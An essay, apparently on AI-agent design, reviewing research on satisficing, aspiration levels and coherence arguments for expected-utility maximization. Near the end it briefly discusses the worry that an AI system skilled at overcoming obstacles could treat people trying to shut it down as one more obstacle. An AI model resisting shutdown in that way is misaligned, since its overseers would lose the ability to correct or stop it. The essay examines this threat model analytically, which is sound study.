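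Over a long task, temporary setbacks can therefore have permanent effects. Suppose that the company has settled at a profit of 4 and a share of 20%. In a one-year slump, the best it can do is a profit of 2 with a share of 30%, or a profit of 1 with 40%. With profit as the retreat variable, it falls back to a profit of 2 and then raises its share to 30%. The next year, the old options return. Starting from its slump targets, the company raises profit to 3 but cannot reach 4 with a 30% share. It then raises its share to 40% and stays there, instead of returning to a profit of 4 and a share of 20%.

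Whether the slump has left the company better off depends on whether a million in profit is worth more than 20 points of market share, and by assumption the company has no answer. This is fine if the goals really are incomparable. But if the owners do have an exchange rate in mind, the procedure can leave them at a worse end point indefinitely, because the company never lowers a target unless it has to.

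### Running a monopoly for fifty periods

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, tested how people handle a long task of this kind. Each of the 63 participants was asked to run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and maximize its long-term profit. The market reacted with delays and inertia. Participants knew only qualitatively how it worked, for example which variables influenced which others and in what direction, so they lacked the equations needed for a standard optimal plan.

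Participants could choose which short-term variables to control and set a target for each. According to Selten, these variables included profit, product quality, brand awareness and unit cost. The computer then reported whether the targets were feasible and whether they could be raised. Participants could change their goals or targets at any time before carrying out a plan.

In 92% of periods, participants finished with more than one goal variable. The researchers then tested three predictions of the theory: people should raise exactly one target when the current ones are feasible and improvable, lower exactly one when they are infeasible, and otherwise move on to the next period. Because a prediction that allows more outcomes is more likely to be right, the researchers subtracted the share of possible changes each prediction allowed from its success rate. Selten reported that the theory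 still did well by the standards of such experiments. The software may have helped, since it gave people exactly the feedback the theory calls for. Changing one target at a time is also only part of the theory, and doesn't show that people have a stable urgency order.

Participants' choice of goals seems to have mattered a lot. A company that neglects quality makes more money this period but loses customers later, and neglecting advertising has a similar effect. Participants therefore needed goals that covered quality and brand awareness as well as current profit. Those who more often chose goals that fitted this causal structure tended to earn more. The most successful participant, who did so in every period, never saw the equations but earned over 94% of what a planner who knew them exactly could have earned.

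Participants who stuck with their goals also tended to have higher long-term profits. In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, which describes the same 50-period task, Selten (2008) reported that subjects with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the rest.

These are correlations, and they have at least two other explanations. People who are doing well have little reason to change their goals, so success may cause persistence. Or people who understood the market may have picked sensible goals early and had no need to replace them. Telling a participant with bad goals to stick with them would probably not help.

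In the 2008 results, this kind of satisficing was also less stable for some subjects than the theory predicts. Many subjects reached a nearly stationary situation, in which their targets hardly changed for several periods, and those who did tended to be more successful. According to the theory, they should have stayed there, but some left to look for a more profitable stationary situation. In the grid above, this would be like a company voluntarily giving up a profit of 4 and a share of 20% because it suspects that another end point is worth more.

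To do that, a person needs some way to compare end points. These subjects could compare them by profit, because the experimenters had asked them to maximize it and paid them in proportion to it. Quality and brand awareness were only means to profit. So the experiment shows that people can use several targets to pursue a single score they don't know how to maximize directly. It is much weaker evidence about people whose goals can't be compared at all, and it can't show whether such people would leave a settled position.

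### Targets for risk

The theory has to handle uncertainty, and Selten did this by making safety one of the goals. In a second experiment he described in 2011, participants ran a financial institution that could go bankrupt in a rare but severe crisis. They didn't know how many of their investments would default in a crisis, or how likely a crisis was in any period. But they could set a target for the highest default rates the institution should be able to survive.

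A participant who sets such a target doesn't have to estimate probabilities, only to divide events into those worth preparing for and those to ignore. This lets an agent of type (a) choose an action even though nearly every action has some unsatisfactory possible outcome. It only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide where to draw the line, and a crisis beyond that line will still ruin the institution.

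Selten compared these participants with a control group who made the investment decisions directly, without tools for setting goals. The control group took on more risk as quiet periods went by, although those periods had taught them nothing about how bad a crisis would be. Participants with explicit goals kept their risk more level. Selten's explanation was that people who have to set a target for surviving a crisis notice that they have learned nothing new about crises. This is better evidence for the value of explicit targets than the monopoly correlations, because the experimenters decided who had the goal-setting tools.

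### What people program

Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, looked for the same habits in computer programs. They asked computer science students to write agents for two problems with known optimal solutions, and told them their grades depended on how well the agents did. They then used questionnaires to check what strategy each student had intended.

In the first problem, 41 students wrote agents that shop for a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each store visit costs 15, and the agent can return to any earlier store for free. This is Weitzman's problem with identical boxes, so the best rule is to buy as soon as a price is at or below 789. The total cost then also averages about 789. Fourteen students were told to write the best agent they could, and their agents averaged 828. The other 27 were told to copy their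 own way of shopping, and their agents averaged 835. The difference was not statistically significant. An agent that always visits seven stores and buys at the cheapest would also average about 835.

None of the students used the optimal threshold, though a few came close with rules such as buying below 800. About 30 of the 41 combined two rules. Their agents bought at once if the price was below some level, and otherwise took the cheapest offer after visiting a set number of stores. Rosenfeld and Kraus saw this as a form of retreat, because the agent gives up its price target after enough failures. In this problem the retreat is a mistake, since a run of high prices doesn't make a good price at the next store any less likely.

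In the second problem, 57 other students wrote agents that set the price and quality of a monopolist's product for 50 periods. The problem had no randomness and only two unknown numbers, which an agent could work out from its first two periods, but no student took this approach. The average agent earned 32% less than the optimum, although the best came within 5% of it.

Three judges, two of them from outside the research team, classified the programs. On average they found elements of aspiration adaptation in about 44 of the 57, mostly because the program dealt with one variable before the other. That count is generous, since about half of the 44 searched for only one variable and set the other by a fixed formula, which the paper calls a trivial case. Only about five went back to adjust a variable they had already set. The judges also disagreed about which programs had searched for a good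 quality level and which had used a formula. One judge counted 9 that searched for price and then quality, and another counted 23.

In later work, Rosenfeld and Kraus also analyzed strategies that people described but did not program, and negotiations over five or six variables. They again found key elements of the theory in the overwhelming majority of cases. But unlike Selten's theory, each of the two programming problems has a single score that combines everything. The students' agents also adjusted price and quality directly, while Selten's decision makers set targets for results and then look for a plan. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general tendency to handle one thing at a time and stop at a good enough result than for the theory as a whole.

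Setting price first made sense in the monopoly problem because the best price is the same at any quality, while the best quality depends on the price. An agent loses nothing by this order, so the average agent's 32% shortfall must have come from the values it settled for and the periods it spent finding them.

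## Do rising aspirations end in maximizing?

Selten's decision makers raise a target only after learning that the next step up is feasible. An agent that pursues one goal and can't check feasibility in advance must rely on its own results. Simon thought that if such an agent raises its aspiration level after easy searches and lowers it after hard ones, it will tend to end up with only one or a few satisfactory options, which he called "near-uniqueness".

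Simon left the rule vague. The simplest way to make it exact is a weighted average:

new level = w × last level + (1 − w) × last result

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w means slower adjustment. Suppose w is 0.8, the agent starts with a level of 10, and four options are worth 12, 15, 18 and 20. All four are satisfactory at first. If the agent finds the 20 first and keeps taking it, its level rises to 12, 13.6, 14.9 and then 15.9, so the 12 and the 15 are no longer satisfactory. After ten results the level is 18.9, and only the 20 is still satisfactory.

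But this depends on what the agent finds first. If it starts with the 15, its aspiration level rises towards 15 but never passes it, so the 15 stays satisfactory and the agent never looks at the 18 or the 20. Repeated success only raises the level towards what the agent already gets, so to end up maximizing, the agent also needs something that lifts the level above its usual results.

Uneven adjustment can keep an agent's aspiration level above what an option yields on average. Simon thought that levels probably don't rise and fall in the same way. Suppose an option yields 10 and 20 in turn, and the agent's level moves halfway towards any better result but only a tenth of the way towards a worse one. The level then settles between about 18 and 19, although the option averages 15, so the agent is never content with it for long.

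### How a satisficer can learn to pick the best option

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, worked out conditions under which a moving level leads to the best option. Their agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, called acts, and knows only what happened when it tried them. It scores each act by adding up the act's past results, each measured from the current aspiration level H:

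score of an act = sum over all its past uses of (result − H)

The agent always takes the act with the highest score, and an untried act scores 0. Because the score is a total, each use of an act raises its score if the result is above H and lowers it if the result is below H.

An agent chooses between two acts, one that always yields 5 and one that always yields 8. With H = 4, the first act it tries gets a positive score, which is higher than the untried act's 0. The agent therefore repeats that act forever, whether it yields 5 or 8.

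With H = 10, both acts fall short. One use of the 5 lowers its score to −5, so the agent switches to the 8, which loses 2 points each time. After three uses the 8 is at −6, and the agent goes back to the 5. After seven choices, two of the 5 and five of the 8, both scores are −10 and the cycle starts again. The agent therefore chooses the 5 in 2/7 of its choices and the 8 in 5/7. In general, each act's share is inversely proportional to its shortfall from H.

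| Aspiration level H | What the agent does | Long-run share of the better act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | keeps whichever act it tries first | 0% or 100% |
| 6 | tries the 5 at most once, then keeps the 8 | 100% |
| 8.1 | alternates | 97% |
| 9 | alternates | 80% |
| 10 | alternates | 71% |
| 20 | alternates | 56% |

(This is the same rule as the one in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, which divides each score by the total number of choices.)

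A higher level doesn't always bring the agent closer to maximizing. The best fixed levels lie above 5 and no higher than 8, where only the better act is satisfactory. At 20, the two acts look almost equally bad and the agent chooses nearly at random. An agent that doesn't know what the acts pay can't pick a level in the right range, so Gilboa and Schmeidler let the level move. They call an adjustment rule "realistic" if it pulls the level towards the best average result so far:

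new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × (highest average result of any act tried so far)

Realism alone isn't enough to ensure maximizing. If H starts at 4 and the agent tries the 5 first, H rises towards 5 from below and the agent never tries anything else. The rule must also be "ambitious", which it can be in two ways.

One way to make the agent choose the best act almost all the time is to start with a high aspiration level, H. If H starts at 10, the agent tries both acts, and H then falls towards 8. The better act's shortfall shrinks towards zero while the worse act's stays near 3, so the better act's share approaches 100%. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that this also works when results vary randomly, provided the acts have finite averages and variances. For any chosen probability below 100%, a high enough starting level makes the best act's share approach 100% with at least that probability.

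A "high enough" starting level may be very high, though. The agent has to stay dissatisfied until it has tried every act often enough to estimate its average well, and H is falling in the meantime. Suppose there are two acts, results almost always fall within a range of 10, and ten tries of each act are enough. By the formula in the proof, a safe starting level is then about 1,350 above the lowest result if α is 0.9, but only about 30 above it if α is 0.99. Lower levels may work too, since the formula gives a level that is sure to be sufficient, not the lowest one that is. Still, a designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't tell whether a given starting level is high enough.

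The other kind of ambition doesn't need this knowledge. From time to time, the agent sets H a fixed amount above the best average so far. If it has been choosing the act that pays 5 and H jumps to 6, that act becomes unsatisfactory, the agent tries the one that pays 8, and H climbs towards 8. These jumps must never stop, but their share of all choices must keep shrinking. Then the best act's share approaches 100% with probability 1, whatever the payoffs and the starting level. If the agent always kept H one unit above the best average, H would stay at 9, and a fifth of its choices would go to the worse act forever.

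### What a designer could leave out

A designer who wants the agent to remain a satisficer could start the level low and never let it jump. This works when results are steady, as in the example, but it is a weaker safeguard when they are random. The level follows the running average with a delay, so a few poor results can leave the average of the 5 below the level. The untried act then has the higher score. If the agent tries the 8 and gets typical results, its level rises and the 5 no longer satisfies it.

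Capping the aspiration level is safer. If H can never rise above 4, the agent keeps the 5 unless its average drops below 4. The agent would then be a satisficer of type (b), which accepts an option because the option's average reaches the level, and the agent's standard would stay where the designer put it. But the agent might take the 5 forever when it could have had the 8.

The realistic part is harder to drop, because an agent that can't lower an unreachable aspiration level never settles on anything. But suppose the ceiling is 4 and the only acts yield 2 and 3. The agent starts out dissatisfied, tries both, and lowers its level towards 3. It ends up choosing the better act almost all the time, just like an agent that started with high ambitions. A designer who sets the target too high may therefore build an optimizer by accident.

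The theorem also depends on details that a designer could change. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent rescores all its past results whenever its aspiration level, H, changes. If each result kept its original score, a very high starting H could leave the best act so far behind that the agent never returned to it. Starting high would then no longer reliably lead to the best act, although occasional jumps in H would still work. The agent also chooses acts by their total scores but adjusts H using averages. If it used averages for both, it might never retry an act that did badly the first few times.

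For long tasks, the biggest limitation is that the agent must face the same choice repeatedly. The result concerns shares in the limit and gives no bound on how soon the agent reaches them, so a project of 500 steps might end before the first jump. Most projects also consist of different decisions. An agent that has learned to expect 8 at one stage may next face acts that yield 9 and 20. If it tries the 9 first, it is satisfied again, and only a later jump would make it look further. Learning which act is best at the first stage hasn't made it a maximizer in general.

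Even when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, rising aspirations don't always lead it to maximize. When acts resemble each other, as prices of $20 and $20.01 do, the agent can use its experience with one to judge the other. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* showed that the similar theorem Gilboa and Schmeidler expected for this case generally fails. For one broad class of similarity functions, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the edge of the range, such as the lowest or highest possible price. Getting close to the best act requires a different kind of similarity function and a modified rule for adjusting the aspiration level.

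### Why the same kind of adjustment can stop short of the best

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied an agent that has only a tendency to choose each act and keeps no record of how well each has done. A payoff above the aspiration level strengthens the tendency to repeat the act, and one below it weakens that tendency. The level moves towards the payoffs the agent gets.

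Adjusting the aspiration level can help this agent, which might otherwise be dissatisfied with even its best option. But Börgers and Sarin found that the adjustment also causes lasting departures from maximizing through probability matching, which means picking an option about as often as it pays off instead of always picking the one that pays off most.

For example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons that pay either 1 or 0. The good button pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the bad one with probability 0.3. If a payoff beats the agent's aspiration level, the agent raises its probability of pressing that button by (payoff − level) times the distance left to 1. If the payoff falls short, the agent cuts that probability by the fraction (level − payoff). With the level at 0.5, each success moves the probability halfway to 1 and each failure moves it halfway to 0. The good button still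 fails 30% of the time, and each failure makes the agent more likely to press the bad one. In the long run, the agent presses the good button 70% of the time and earns an average of 0.58 per press, when it could earn 0.7 by always pressing the good button. If the level instead follows the payoffs in small steps, it ends up near 0.57, and the agent presses the good button about 68% of the time.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent and Börgers and Sarin's agent differ mostly in what they remember. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent remembers the average result of every act and ties its aspiration level to the best average, so one bad result hardly affects an act with a long record. Börgers and Sarin's agent reacts to each payoff as it comes. Rising aspirations seem to lead to maximizing only if the agent already keeps track of which option is best, and then much of the maximizing comes from the record-keeping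 rather than the aspirations.

An agent can also learn to maximize without better memory. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes an agent that always plays safe with results above its reference point and takes risks with results below it. By adjusting the reference point, the agent can still learn to choose by average payoff. But this result is for a symmetric world, and many long projects have lopsided risks, such as a small chance of ruin.

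### How managers move their targets

Most research on companies' targets starts from a formula in Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*:

new target = a₁ × last target + a₂ × last result + a₃ × last result of comparable firms

The three weights add up to 1. Without the last term, which covers rivals, the formula is the weighted average from the start of the section.

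Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, tested a close variant of this formula with groups that played the top management teams of simulated companies. In this "attainment discrepancy" model, managers start from the last target and adjust it for the gap between target and result. If they add 30% of the gap, the new target is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the result, so the model is again a weighted average. Lant compared it with models in which managers base their targets on expectations. A later field study, *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, cites Lant's findings as support for the discrepancy model and reports the same pattern in a real company.

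If managers also add a fixed stretch each year, the target can stay above results. Suppose results stay at 100, and each year managers close 30% of the gap between the target and results, then add 3. The target settles at 110, where the correction of −3 cancels the stretch. The company then misses its target by 10 every year, and if misses make it search for improvements, it never stops searching, much like an agent that is ambitious at every step.

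In *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, Luo and Shinkle (2024) studied the sales targets in executives' bonus plans at 388 listed US companies from 2006 to 2016 (2,109 company-years). A company's current target correlated at 0.987 with its previous target and at 0.983 with its previous sales. These correlations mostly reflect company size, so they aren't strong support for the formula. A company with sales of $100 billion will have a higher target than one with sales of $1 billion under almost any rule. Previous targets and previous sales also correlated with each other at 0.981, so the raw correlations can't show which of them managers relied on.

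The more informative results come from comparing each company with itself over time. Companies gave more weight to recent results and less to old targets in volatile industries and in industries with many different competitors. In fast-growing industries, they gave less weight to their own recent results and more to old targets and other firms' results. This suggests that managers don't use one fixed w for the whole life of a company.

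Neither kind of result shows that companies satisfice. Boards pay executives to reach bonus targets, but a company that reaches its target in October keeps selling. To find out whether a target works as an aspiration level, researchers have to compare how companies behave above and below it.

INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) describes Henrich Greve's research on radio stations, which linked their market shares to their changes of format. The best-known version of the study appeared in 1998. Its main idea is that stations are more likely to make risky changes when their performance is below their aspiration level. Greve's *Sticky aspirations* (2002) adds that companies update their levels at different speeds. If results fall from 20 to 10 and stay there, a company that gives its old level a weight of w = 0.9 in each update still has a level of about 16 after five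 periods, so it has good reason to change something. A company with w = 0.3 has a level of almost exactly 10 and treats the low results as normal. Quick adjustment therefore makes an agent more demanding after success but also quicker to accept failure.

This evidence is ambiguous because a maximizer would also change course after poor results, which suggest that its current strategy is worse than the alternatives. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* simulated companies that maximize, and they passed the standard tests for aspiration-level behavior. Several of the field's founding studies could therefore have reported satisficing where there was none. The studies can still be right about when companies change, but their results don't show whether a company still satisfices or has drifted into maximizing.

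There is also some doubt that high aspirations make people search more, as they do in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. In the bandit experiments in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation*, people with high aspirations explored more narrowly and stuck more to options they already favored. The proposed explanation is that people sort results into successes and failures, which strengthens their opinions about the options. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work on companies as showing that the aspiration level with the best long-run performance is lower in more turbulent environments. So a company trying to perform as well as possible might sometimes have to lower its aspiration level.

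### Whether people keep satisficing when they don't have to

A person might satisfice only out of habit or ignorance, and stop satisficing after thinking about it. Werner Güth and his colleagues tested a similar possibility by making people follow a satisficing procedure and then letting them abandon it. They call a theory "absorbable" if people still follow it once they know it.

Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009), in *Satisficing in sales competition*, had 128 students in Jena run companies in markets with two sellers. Demand could be 12, 24 or 48, with equal probability. For each level of demand, a seller chose a quantity, predicted the rival's quantity, and named a profit that would satisfy them. The price was demand minus the two quantities. With demand at 24, a seller who chose 5 and expected the rival to sell 8 would predict a price of 11 and a profit of 55, so an aspiration of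 50 was achievable but one of 60 was not. A seller counted as satisficing if all three aspirations were achievable.

For the first 12 periods, the software didn't let sellers continue until their aspirations were achievable. About 77% were achievable at the first attempt. When one wasn't, sellers could lower it, choose another quantity, or change their prediction. Two thirds of their changes were to the aspiration and about 17% to their own quantity. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that lowering an aspiration is easier because it takes no calculation. In Simon's terms, these sellers weren't very persistent, since a persistent agent looks for new options before it lowers its standards.

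For the next 12 periods, the software still showed sellers whether they were satisficing, but they could ignore it. In each period, more than 60% of sellers satisficed, and the share stayed about the same. Almost half (48%) satisficed in at least the last nine periods, and only 11% never did.

This is decent but limited evidence that satisficing survives when nobody enforces it. When the software reported an unachievable aspiration in the second phase, sellers revised something in only 150 of 1,368 cases, so most of those who satisficed had named achievable profits from the start. No control group skipped the first phase, so it is unclear how much the practice mattered. The researchers taught satisficing through practice, without arguing for it, and nobody gave the sellers the case for maximizing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would do after considering Philip Pettit's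 objection.

Complexity may also affect whether people satisfice. Berninghaus and colleagues cite an earlier investment experiment in which people took up satisficing when there were two possible states of the world but were less likely to do so with three. But in a related market with three sellers, more than 96% of participants ended up satisficing.

The sellers' aspirations rose during the first phase, mostly in the first four periods when demand was low or medium, and were higher on average in the second phase. But they leveled off below the profits the sellers expected. Among those who satisficed, 94% set at least one aspiration below the profit they predicted, and 70% set all three below it. The gap between aspirations and predicted profits narrowed only in the first phase.

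Part of this gap may come from how the experiment paid people. When a payment depended on aspirations, sellers earned the amount of their aspiration if their actual profit covered it. If it didn't, they earned a lower aspiration that their profit did cover, if there was one. Setting a modest aspiration therefore protected sellers in case their profit was low. But in the three-seller experiment, where this motive was weaker, about 77% still set at least one aspiration below what they expected to earn.

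To count as maximizing, a seller had to choose the most profitable quantities given their own predictions and aspire to the full profit. Only 3.3% of sellers met both conditions in the first phase and 3.4% in the second. Sellers' aspirations had already stopped rising by the end of the 24 periods, and the sellers were no closer to maximizing than when they started. However, 24 periods is a short time, and facing a new rival each period made it harder to learn from experience.

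## Do good-enough steps add up to a good-enough project?

Suppose a builder splits a project into ten stages and accepts each stage once it is 90% likely to work. If the project needs all ten and they fail independently, the chance that it works is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To make the whole project 90% likely to work, the builder would need each stage to be about 98.95% likely to work, or about 99.9% if there were a hundred stages.

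Failures are often linked, which can raise or lower the project's chance of success. If all ten stages depend on one supplier and fail only when the supplier does, the project works 90% of the time. If the failures never coincide and exactly one stage fails each time, the project never works. Each stage works 90% of the time in both cases, so the builder can't tell the projects apart by looking at one stage at a time.

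Redoing failed stages makes the project much more likely to succeed. If the builder notices every failure and reserves one spare attempt for each of the ten stages, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the project succeeds 90.4% of the time. If the stages instead share a pool of three spare attempts, the project succeeds 96.6% of the time, because most stages never need a spare and an unlucky stage can use several. However, someone then has to track how many spares the whole project has used.

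### The case for a single objective

Standards for single steps therefore have to answer to something about the whole. A stronger claim is that the agent needs a context-invariant objective (one fixed ranking of outcomes). The best argument for this has four premises:

1. The value of an early step depends on what later steps will do with it.
2. Long plans break, so the agent has to keep finding new routes to the same target.
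3. An agent that judges its steps by conflicting standards undoes its own work, or lets others profit from the conflict.
4. Only a fixed ranking of outcomes prevents such conflicts.

If all four are true, an agent that reliably finishes long projects must have such a ranking, even if it looks like a satisficer. That wouldn't mean the agent maximizes, because an agent can rank outcomes and still accept anything above a certain line.

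### Judging a step by the position it leaves

Early steps can limit later ones, as when a cheap foundation rules out a second floor. Simon's compromise was to judge each step by both its immediate pay-off and the "position" it leaves for later steps. In economic terms, these are consumption and savings.

Simon illustrated this with a version of chess in which players earn money every ten moves for the pieces they still have, at arbitrary rates such as 1 for a queen and 10 for a rook. A player considering only the next payment will give up the queen to save a rook, and will then have to defend the rooks without the strongest piece. The player should therefore also value the position at the end of the ten moves, much as a company puts a depreciated value on a machine. Simon admitted that an exact value requires planning beyond the ten moves. If later pay-offs count for less, errors in this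 value matter less.

A satisficer may need only a floor that separates acceptable positions from unacceptable ones, rather than an exact value for each position. Suppose the builder has 100 days for the ten stages and can always finish a stage in nine days. The builder then accepts a method only if it leaves at least nine days for each remaining stage. A slow but better method that takes 14 days for the first stage is acceptable, because it leaves 86 days for work that needs 81. A method that takes 20 days is unacceptable, because it leaves only 80.

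Good-enough steps do add up if the floor meets three conditions:

- The project starts at or above the floor.
- From every acceptable position, the agent can find a step to another acceptable position.
- An acceptable position at the end is a finished project.

The agent never has to decide which of two acceptable positions is better.

Simon's player in ordinary chess uses a floor of this kind. From a won position there is always a move that keeps the win, so the player only has to notice when a move would turn a win into a draw or a loss. But a player could move between won positions indefinitely and never win, even though every move was good enough. Chess has rules against endless repetition for this reason. A project also needs a limit on time or steps, and the builder's floor includes one because the builder has a limited number of days.

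It is hard to know where to set the floor. If each stage actually takes 11 days, the first five stages all pass the builder's test, but the builder then has 45 days left for work that needs 55. Aspiration propagation, which converts a target for the whole task into targets for each situation, is one way to calculate floors that avoid this problem.

### Coming back to the same target

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues for the premise about broken plans. An AI system that switched to a new target after every obstacle would rarely reach a distant one. To succeed in a world full of surprises, it has to keep returning to the same target. The post describes this as "wanting" the target in a behaviorist sense, which leaves open what happens inside the system.

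This is a good argument for a constant target, but the target doesn't have to be "as much as possible". A builder who replaces a bankrupt supplier and then repairs flood damage is working toward the same goal throughout, which may be a sound house below a certain price. The post acknowledges that an AI system can be partly rather than maximally goal-oriented.

The constant part may also lie outside the agent. One commenter pointed out that a language model could suggest a way to reach X whenever someone asked, with that person supplying the target and the latest obstacle each time. Another commenter discussed one of the post's examples of a long task, a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. The writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and consult the note while writing each chapter. But if the plot breaks down halfway through, someone has to change the note and still know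 what the series is for.

The main worry in the post is that a system good at getting past obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. A bounded target doesn't remove this worry, because until the agent reaches the target, it has much the same reason as a maximizer to get past obstacles, though it may have less reason to carry on afterwards.

### Choices that depend on order and on the menu

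A satisficer's choices seem to fit the premise about conflicting standards, because they can change for reasons that look irrelevant, such as the order of the options. An agent of type (a) with an aspiration level of 10 takes the 12 if it examines options worth 7, 12 and 20 in that order, but takes the 20 if it examines them in reverse.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, give a way to judge how serious this problem is. Their satisficer takes the first option that reaches the threshold, or the last one on the list if none does. One of their tests cuts a list in two and has the agent choose from each part, then between the two winners. The agent should end up with the same option it would choose from the whole list. The satisficer passes this test. If 12 reaches the threshold and 7 doesn't, it takes the 12 from the list 7, 12, 5, 20. Cutting that list in the middle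 makes the winners 12 and 20, and the satisficer still takes the 12 because it comes first.

Some simple stopping rules give a different result when a list is split. Suppose a searcher goes through a list until the value drops, then takes the option just before the drop, or the last option if the value never drops. From 5, 8, 6, 20, the searcher takes the 8. If the list is split in half, the searcher takes the 8 from the first half and the 20 from the second. Applying the rule again to 8 and 20, the searcher takes the 20.

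Rubinstein and Salant proved that the rules that pass are exactly those that maximize a ranking with ties and break each tie by choosing either the first or the last of the tied options. A satisficer's ranking has only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. It chooses the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Order therefore affects its choice only between options with the same grade.

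So a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level already has a context-invariant objective, though a very coarse one that only sorts outcomes into good enough and not good enough. This makes the argument for such an objective easier to accept, but also a much weaker objection to satisficing, because the objective gives an agent no reason to look for more once it has reached a good-enough outcome.

The situation is different if the threshold changes with the set of options. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, gives an example with four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3:

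| Options offered | Threshold | Acceptable options |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The option worth 1 is acceptable when all four options are available, but not when the worthless option is removed. This violates contraction consistency, which requires an option that is acceptable in a large set to stay acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. In Tyson's explanation, the agent always prefers the option worth 3 to the option worth 1, but it may not notice this preference when the set is larger and more complicated. Its ranking is fixed and complete, and only its ability to perceive that ranking varies. Choices that vary with context are therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a fixed ranking.

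Dividing up a decision can change what an agent like this chooses. If it chooses from all four options at once, it may take the 1. If it chooses from two pairs and then between the winners, it always ends up with the 3, whatever the pairs are. A planner with limited attention might therefore do better with several small comparisons than with one long list.

Under Tyson's axioms, though, when new options join a set, the threshold can only stay where it is, fall, or rise above everything in the old set.

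Simple choice rules may have to depend somewhat on context. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models the agent as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. Any rule less complex than utility maximization shows framing effects, such as sensitivity to the order of the options. The rules that best trade off utility against complexity are forms of satisficing that depend on what the agent has already seen.

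### When inconsistency leads to a sure loss

Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 10 holds something worth 20, and a trader offers it a series of swaps, each for something worth 1 less. An agent that follows Simon's rule has already stopped searching, so it has no reason to swap. A more careless satisficer might agree, since 19 is also enough, but it would have to refuse the eleventh swap, which would leave it with 9, so it can lose at most its surplus of 10.

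This protection disappears if the agent judges each swap separately and accepts a cost of 1 each time. Thirty swaps then cost 30. Like the builder who accepts ten stages at 90%, this agent has a standard for each step but no limit on the total.

A trader can also exploit the agent in Tyson's example. Suppose the agent holds the option worth 3, and the trader offers to exchange it for any of the other three, listing the option worth 1 first. That option is acceptable in a set of four, so the agent may take it. The trader then offers the option worth 3 back for a small fee. With only two options to compare, the agent sees the difference and pays, and the trader can start again. This works only if the agent keeps reopening settled choices and the trader controls which options it sees. An agent that keeps its current option as long as that option is satisfactory turns down the first exchange.

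Writers on AI safety have often used examples like these to argue that capable agents will maximize expected utility. They appeal to "coherence theorems", according to which any other agent is liable to choose a plan that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, lists four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for it to count as an expected-utility maximizer. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that violates these axioms is liable to choose such a plan. Showing that requires further arguments, whose assumptions may be false.

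Thornley concentrates on the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option would make it prefer that one. A company with separate targets for profit and market share violates this axiom if it has no exchange rate between them. Suppose it moves from a profit of 4 million and a 20% share to a profit of 3 million and a 40% share, and then to a profit of 4 million and a 10% share. Neither move is plainly a mistake, but the company ends up with the same profit and half its original market share.

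The company can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would refuse a 10% share at a profit of 4 million if it had already given up a 20% share at the same profit. Thornley showed that an agent can follow this rule without acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. In long projects, the agent often doesn't know what offers are coming, but losses that result from this don't show that anything is wrong with its preferences.

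This is a counterexample to the premise that only a fixed ranking of outcomes prevents conflict. The company has no complete ranking, yet it avoids the loss by remembering what it has refused.

An agent of type (b) needs a different defense. It has no gaps of this kind, because every plan either reaches its level or doesn't, but it violates the axiom of independence. For example, with a level of 9, it prefers a certain 10 to a certain 8. If it gets its choice only when a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, the expected values are 5 and 4. Both are below its level, so it no longer prefers either. It might take the 4 arbitrarily, so it needs a fallback rule for when no option is good enough.

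Rohin Shah raised a different objection to the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximizer. A satisficer that stops at 9 is also a maximizer in this sense, but that gives it no reason to continue.

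Thornley holds that some agents can't count as expected-utility maximizers. This is compatible with Shah's argument because Shah's utility function scores entire histories, including the agent's own actions, while Thornley is concerned with preferences between given options. Neither finds anything in coherence alone that would make an agent want more than enough.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that an agent's actual preferences are what matter. If they conflict, the agent has a reason to change them, which can change its behavior. The reply seems right for an agent whose standards at different stages conflict. It is much weaker against a satisficer with one fixed aspiration level for the whole project, because that agent has no such conflict to resolve.

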